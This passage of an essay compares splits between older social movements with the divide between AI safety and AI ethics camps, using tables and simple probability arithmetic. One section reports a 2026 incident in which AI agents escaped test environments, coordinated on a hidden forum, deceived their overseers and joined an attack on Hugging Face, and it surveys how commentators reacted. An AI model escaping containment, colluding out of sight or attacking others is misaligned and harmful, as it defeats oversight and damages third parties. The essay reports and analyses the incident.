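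| Climate justice and mainstream climate groups | Mostly separate, with some common members | Access and money, partly nationality | Carbon markets, debt, lobbying | Shared demands on loss and damage |
| Arms control and disarmament | Together after 1945, then apart | Credentials and access, partly sex; later nationality | Managing or abolishing nuclear weapons | Shared demand in 1982; dispute over the 2017 treaty |
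| Women of color and mainstream feminism | Mostly separate | Race, class | Whose problems come first | Joint work in 2004; wider agenda since |
| Animal welfare and abolition | One movement | No clear demographic line; some difference in status | Suffering or property | None |
| Health security and health equity | Separate | National wealth | Future or present disease; who gets vaccines | Joint work on influenza since 2011 |
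| AI safety and AI ethics | Separate | Race, sex and discipline, according to critics; nobody has counted | Likelihood of losing control of AI; whose harm comes first | None |

All the older rifts involved a real disagreement about policy or values, so none of them shows that identity alone can keep people apart. The animal movement suggests that disagreement alone can, since its two sides don't seem to differ by race or sex, and their difference in status may have resulted from the disagreement.

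Without that case, every older rift in the table follows a demographic or status line, and a defender of the identity explanation could argue that identity always played a part. They could argue the same if a survey found that abolitionists were much poorer or younger than reformers. But smaller disputes within the other cases give some evidence that people can split without such differences. American negotiators with similar careers took both sides on the nuclear freeze, and professors of similar standing disagreed about adaptation.

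The endings provide a second test. If group identity makes rifts harder to repair, those with the clearest demographic lines should have healed least. Race or nationality clearly divided the sides over environmental justice, adaptation, feminism and pandemic policy. All four pairs reached shared demands or joint work, compared with two of the other three. This is the opposite of what the identity explanation predicts, but the result is fragile:

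- Without the animal movement, the figures are four of four and two of two, so the difference disappears.
- If adaptation counts as absorption because the money hasn't followed, they are three of four and two of three, which is nearly equal.
- With both changes, they are three of four and two of two, which slightly favours the identity explanation.
- If the nuclear case counts as unhealed because of the dispute over the 2017 treaty, they are four of four and one of three, which counts against it more strongly.

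The only conclusion that holds under all of these changes is the modest one that a clear demographic line did not stop most of these groups from working together on something.

### An alliance that held

All of these cases are in the table because someone noticed a rift. Suppose that 300 movements unite people of very different backgrounds, 50 unite people of similar backgrounds, and one in ten of each kind has a bitter rift. That gives 30 rifts in the first group and 5 in the second. Someone who studied only the rifts would find different backgrounds in

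30 / 35 ≈ 86 percent

of them, although background had made no difference to the risk. Finding out whether it does make a difference requires movements with the same gaps and no rift.

Filipino farmworkers in Delano, California, went on strike in September 1965, and a mostly Mexican American union led by Cesar Chavez and Dolores Huerta joined them about a week later. The strikers asked people in distant cities to boycott grapes. Students, clergy, other unions and middle-class shoppers, many of them white, supported the boycott. They differed from the farmworkers in race, income and education at least as much as the conservation groups of 1990 differed from their critics. The alliance still held until the growers signed contracts in July 1970, and the union called on many of the same supporters for later boycotts.

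Control over decisions may explain why. The farmworkers chose the demands, and their supporters had a simple job that gave them little say over the union. The organisers behind the 1990 letter wanted that kind of control over campaigns in their own neighbourhoods. There was more trouble inside the farmworkers' union, where people had to share power. Larry Itliong, who had led the Filipino strikers, resigned in 1971, complaining that Filipino members had too little influence.

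The alliance shows that a wide demographic gap is not enough to cause a lasting rift, even when one side has much more money and education. As a single case, it can't show how common such alliances are.

### Where AI differs

In the other cases, both sides accepted that the main danger existed. Advocates of emissions cuts and of adaptation agreed that the world was warming, and Indonesia's health minister and her critics agreed that bird flu could cause a pandemic. But many AI ethics researchers think the chance of losing control of AI in the foreseeable future is negligible. Bristow and colleagues point out that this disagreement also affects whether people believe those who warn about the risk are sincere. If an engineer warns that her company's product could kill everyone, a listener who thinks this is impossible may conclude that she is deluded or advertising. Distrust that looks like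 prejudice against a group can therefore begin with a disagreement about facts.

This may be the critical difference that Bartha's second condition is meant to identify. None of the older cases shows how two sides can make peace when one thinks the other's main danger is imaginary. The difference matters less for policies that both sides would want anyway, such as a requirement to report security breaches, which makes sense whether one fears an AI takeover or a careless company.

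The industry also has ties to both AI camps. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* lists people who then voiced similar fears, several of whom still worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Infobae's *¿Puede detenerse la inteligencia artificial?* (2026). *The AI Apocalypse?* also asks why such people had taken so long to speak up.

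On the AI ethics side, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a team together at Google. Gebru left in December 2020 in a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, and says Google fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. The FAccT conference has also accepted sponsorship from large technology companies. The signers of the 1990 letter to the Group of Ten could accuse the other side of taking polluters' money without facing the same charge. In AI, each camp can accuse the other of serving the industry and cite examples.

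People also disagree about which AI camp has more status. Bristow and colleagues report that AI ethics researchers see AI safety as better organised and better at recruiting students and placing people in influential posts, but that some in AI safety dispute that their camp has more resources. AI safety may lead in private money and access to governments, and AI ethics in academic standing. In 1990 it was fairly clear which side had jobs and board seats to offer. If each AI camp thinks it is the weaker one, each will expect the other to concede first.

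The AI camps may also have less time. Twenty-nine years passed between the 1990 letter and the 2019 climate platform. At that pace, the AI camps would publish a common programme in 2052, 29 years after the pause letter. According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work might wipe out humanity before 2030. Even if they are wrong, AI systems change so quickly that an agreement about today's products could be out of date before anyone signs it.

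A rift does not have to last 29 years. Forsberg's nuclear freeze campaign won over bishops and former arms negotiators within two years, though it lost some support once its demands became specific. The AI safety and AI ethics camps could probably form an alliance as quickly, but it might fall apart at the first vote on a detailed law.

### What the attacks of 2026 changed

The visible damage from the European heatwave of 2003 and Hurricane Katrina may have helped to end the resistance to adaptation. In July 2026 AI researchers had a comparable shock. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision, escaped the isolated environments where the company was testing them. According to Infobae, investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a hidden forum, and that 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for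 sharing AI models. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own agents had broken into other companies.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote that the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Gebru described the same event as something a company had done. In a post quoted in The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026), she wrote that Hugging Face had caught OpenAI using bots to exploit security flaws. She added that she would have expected a person to go to prison, but the press was talking about "rogue" models instead.

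Gebru took the harm seriously without accepting AI safety's explanation of it, and she does not seem to have moved closer to that explanation since. The headline of a 1 October interview summed up her view as *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026). In the interview, she objected that companies were seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit themselves, when existing laws could already hold them liable. In November, Duran introduced her on his podcast episode *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026) by asking whether the "apocalyptic storyline" was a marketing scheme, though those were his words.

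*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar argument to the officials investigating OpenAI. It argues that if they focus on how the models behaved rather than on what managers decided, they may end up making the company's defence for it.

Other sceptics made partial concessions. According to Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth granted that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that companies must test them far more safely, but he called a popular account of secret AI civilisations dangerously misleading. The journalist Eoin Higgins was less impressed, arguing in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026) that OpenAI had simply failed to restrict the agents properly, and that alarmed observers had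 believed the industry's story about how powerful the agents were. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who has written on the ethics of technology, saw real grounds for concern, above all in the agents' deliberate deception, and wanted governments or other outsiders to evaluate AI systems. None of these is a case of a well-known AI ethics researcher changing her mind about extinction.

A little arithmetic shows why the same event need not bring people together. Suppose that one researcher puts the chance of eventually losing control of AI at 50 percent and another puts it at 2 percent. Both think that an attack like the one in July is three times as likely if AI is on course to escape control as it is otherwise. Each should then multiply her odds by three:

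50:50 becomes 150:50, or 75 percent

2:98 becomes 6:98, or about 6 percent.

Both now think the danger is greater, but the gap between them has grown from 48 to 69 percentage points. If the second researcher thinks a careless company explains the attack equally well either way, she has no reason to change her estimate.

After Katrina, people could see that New Orleans had needed better flood defences without settling such a probability. The attacks of 2026 were a similarly direct argument for secure testing and prompt disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's Hamza Chaudhry compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had leaked into a neighbourhood, and called for transparency, accountability and stronger guardrails. Gebru, whose institute had rejected the pause letter in 2023, also wanted the company held responsible. Both were now criticising the same company, although they did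 so separately, which is weaker than a joint demand.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of their career on climate change, warns against expecting too much from a shock. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the Pakistan floods of 2022 did not lead to changes in proportion to the problem. The essay uses the writer Roman Krznaric's idea that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement, and ideas ready to replace the old ones, all at the same time. In this view, AI now has the crisis and many of the ideas, but not yet a broad movement.

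### Two lessons from environmentalism

Writers on AI draw opposite lessons from the environmental movement. One is to stick to a single subject. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* attributes much of the American movement's trouble to its alliance with one political party and to "mission creep", the gradual addition of other causes. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues that AI safety campaigners who comment on housing or the Middle East risk making people doubt their warnings about AI, just as people would start to doubt an astronomer who warned of an asteroid but kept posting about zoning.

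The broad lesson from *Notes from the other existential risk* is that climate advocates were wrong to treat adaptation as surrender, and that they spent too long on expert warnings before school strikes, divestment campaigns and lawsuits made climate change matter to more people. The essay cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 percent of people worried about losing jobs to AI and only 27 percent worried about rogue systems.

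The dates count against part of the narrow lesson. AI Impacts traces the party divide to defeats over an energy tax in 1993 and the Kyoto climate treaty in 1997. The Sierra Club endorsed reproductive health care for all in 2022, so causes of that kind may have deepened the divide but can hardly have started it. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* concedes that threatened industries spent billions over decades to make the climate look like a left-wing cause, and those industries would have had a reason to do so however disciplined the campaigners were. AI Impacts' advice to find allies in both parties has better support, though the writer admits to knowing this movement better than most other movements and warns against relying on one case.

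The broad lesson also has gaps. People who tell pollsters they are worried about their jobs may never join a campaign, and jobs are not the main concern of either AI camp. The essay says the wider climate movement changed things only "to a degree". It also names differences between AI and climate change that could matter. A handful of companies build the most powerful AI, whereas billions of people emit carbon dioxide, and some people claim that AI will cure cancer, which nobody claimed about fossil fuels.

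Much of the disagreement depends on what supporters must agree to. Suppose that 60 percent of voters want strict rules for powerful AI, 50 percent want action on biased software, and the two opinions are unrelated. A group whose members must support both can appeal to

0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent

of voters. A coalition that people can join for either reason can appeal to

0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 80 percent.

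The narrow lesson is sound advice for a group of the first kind. The 2019 climate platform was closer to the second kind, because organisations could sign it without agreeing about carbon trading. Biased software also differs from zoning as a second cause, because it involves the same companies and regulators as the first cause.

Some readers of *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* wanted AI safety to join the political left, which would have made its members warier of working for AI companies. Another participant replied that much of the left regards AI as a scam, so the alliance would tie AI safety to people who reject its premise. The question of whether the danger is real thus divides even people who are looking for allies.

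People in AI ethics have their own reason to reject a shared label. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, cites the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. President Truman's officials promised Black Americans safety from "lawless" violence, and Murakawa argues that this led reformers to modernise the police instead of questioning the violence that the law allowed. Chen, who directs policy at the research institute Data & Society, fears that the promise of "safe AI" will likewise lead to audits and reporting rules while companies keep gathering data and weakening workers.

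By Bartha's test, whether this analogy holds depends on how a law defines safety, not on whether it uses the word. If auditors could check only whether a system works as its maker intended, Chen's fear would be justified, because a surveillance system could pass that check. A law that also let auditors ask whether anyone should use the system would avoid the problem he describes.
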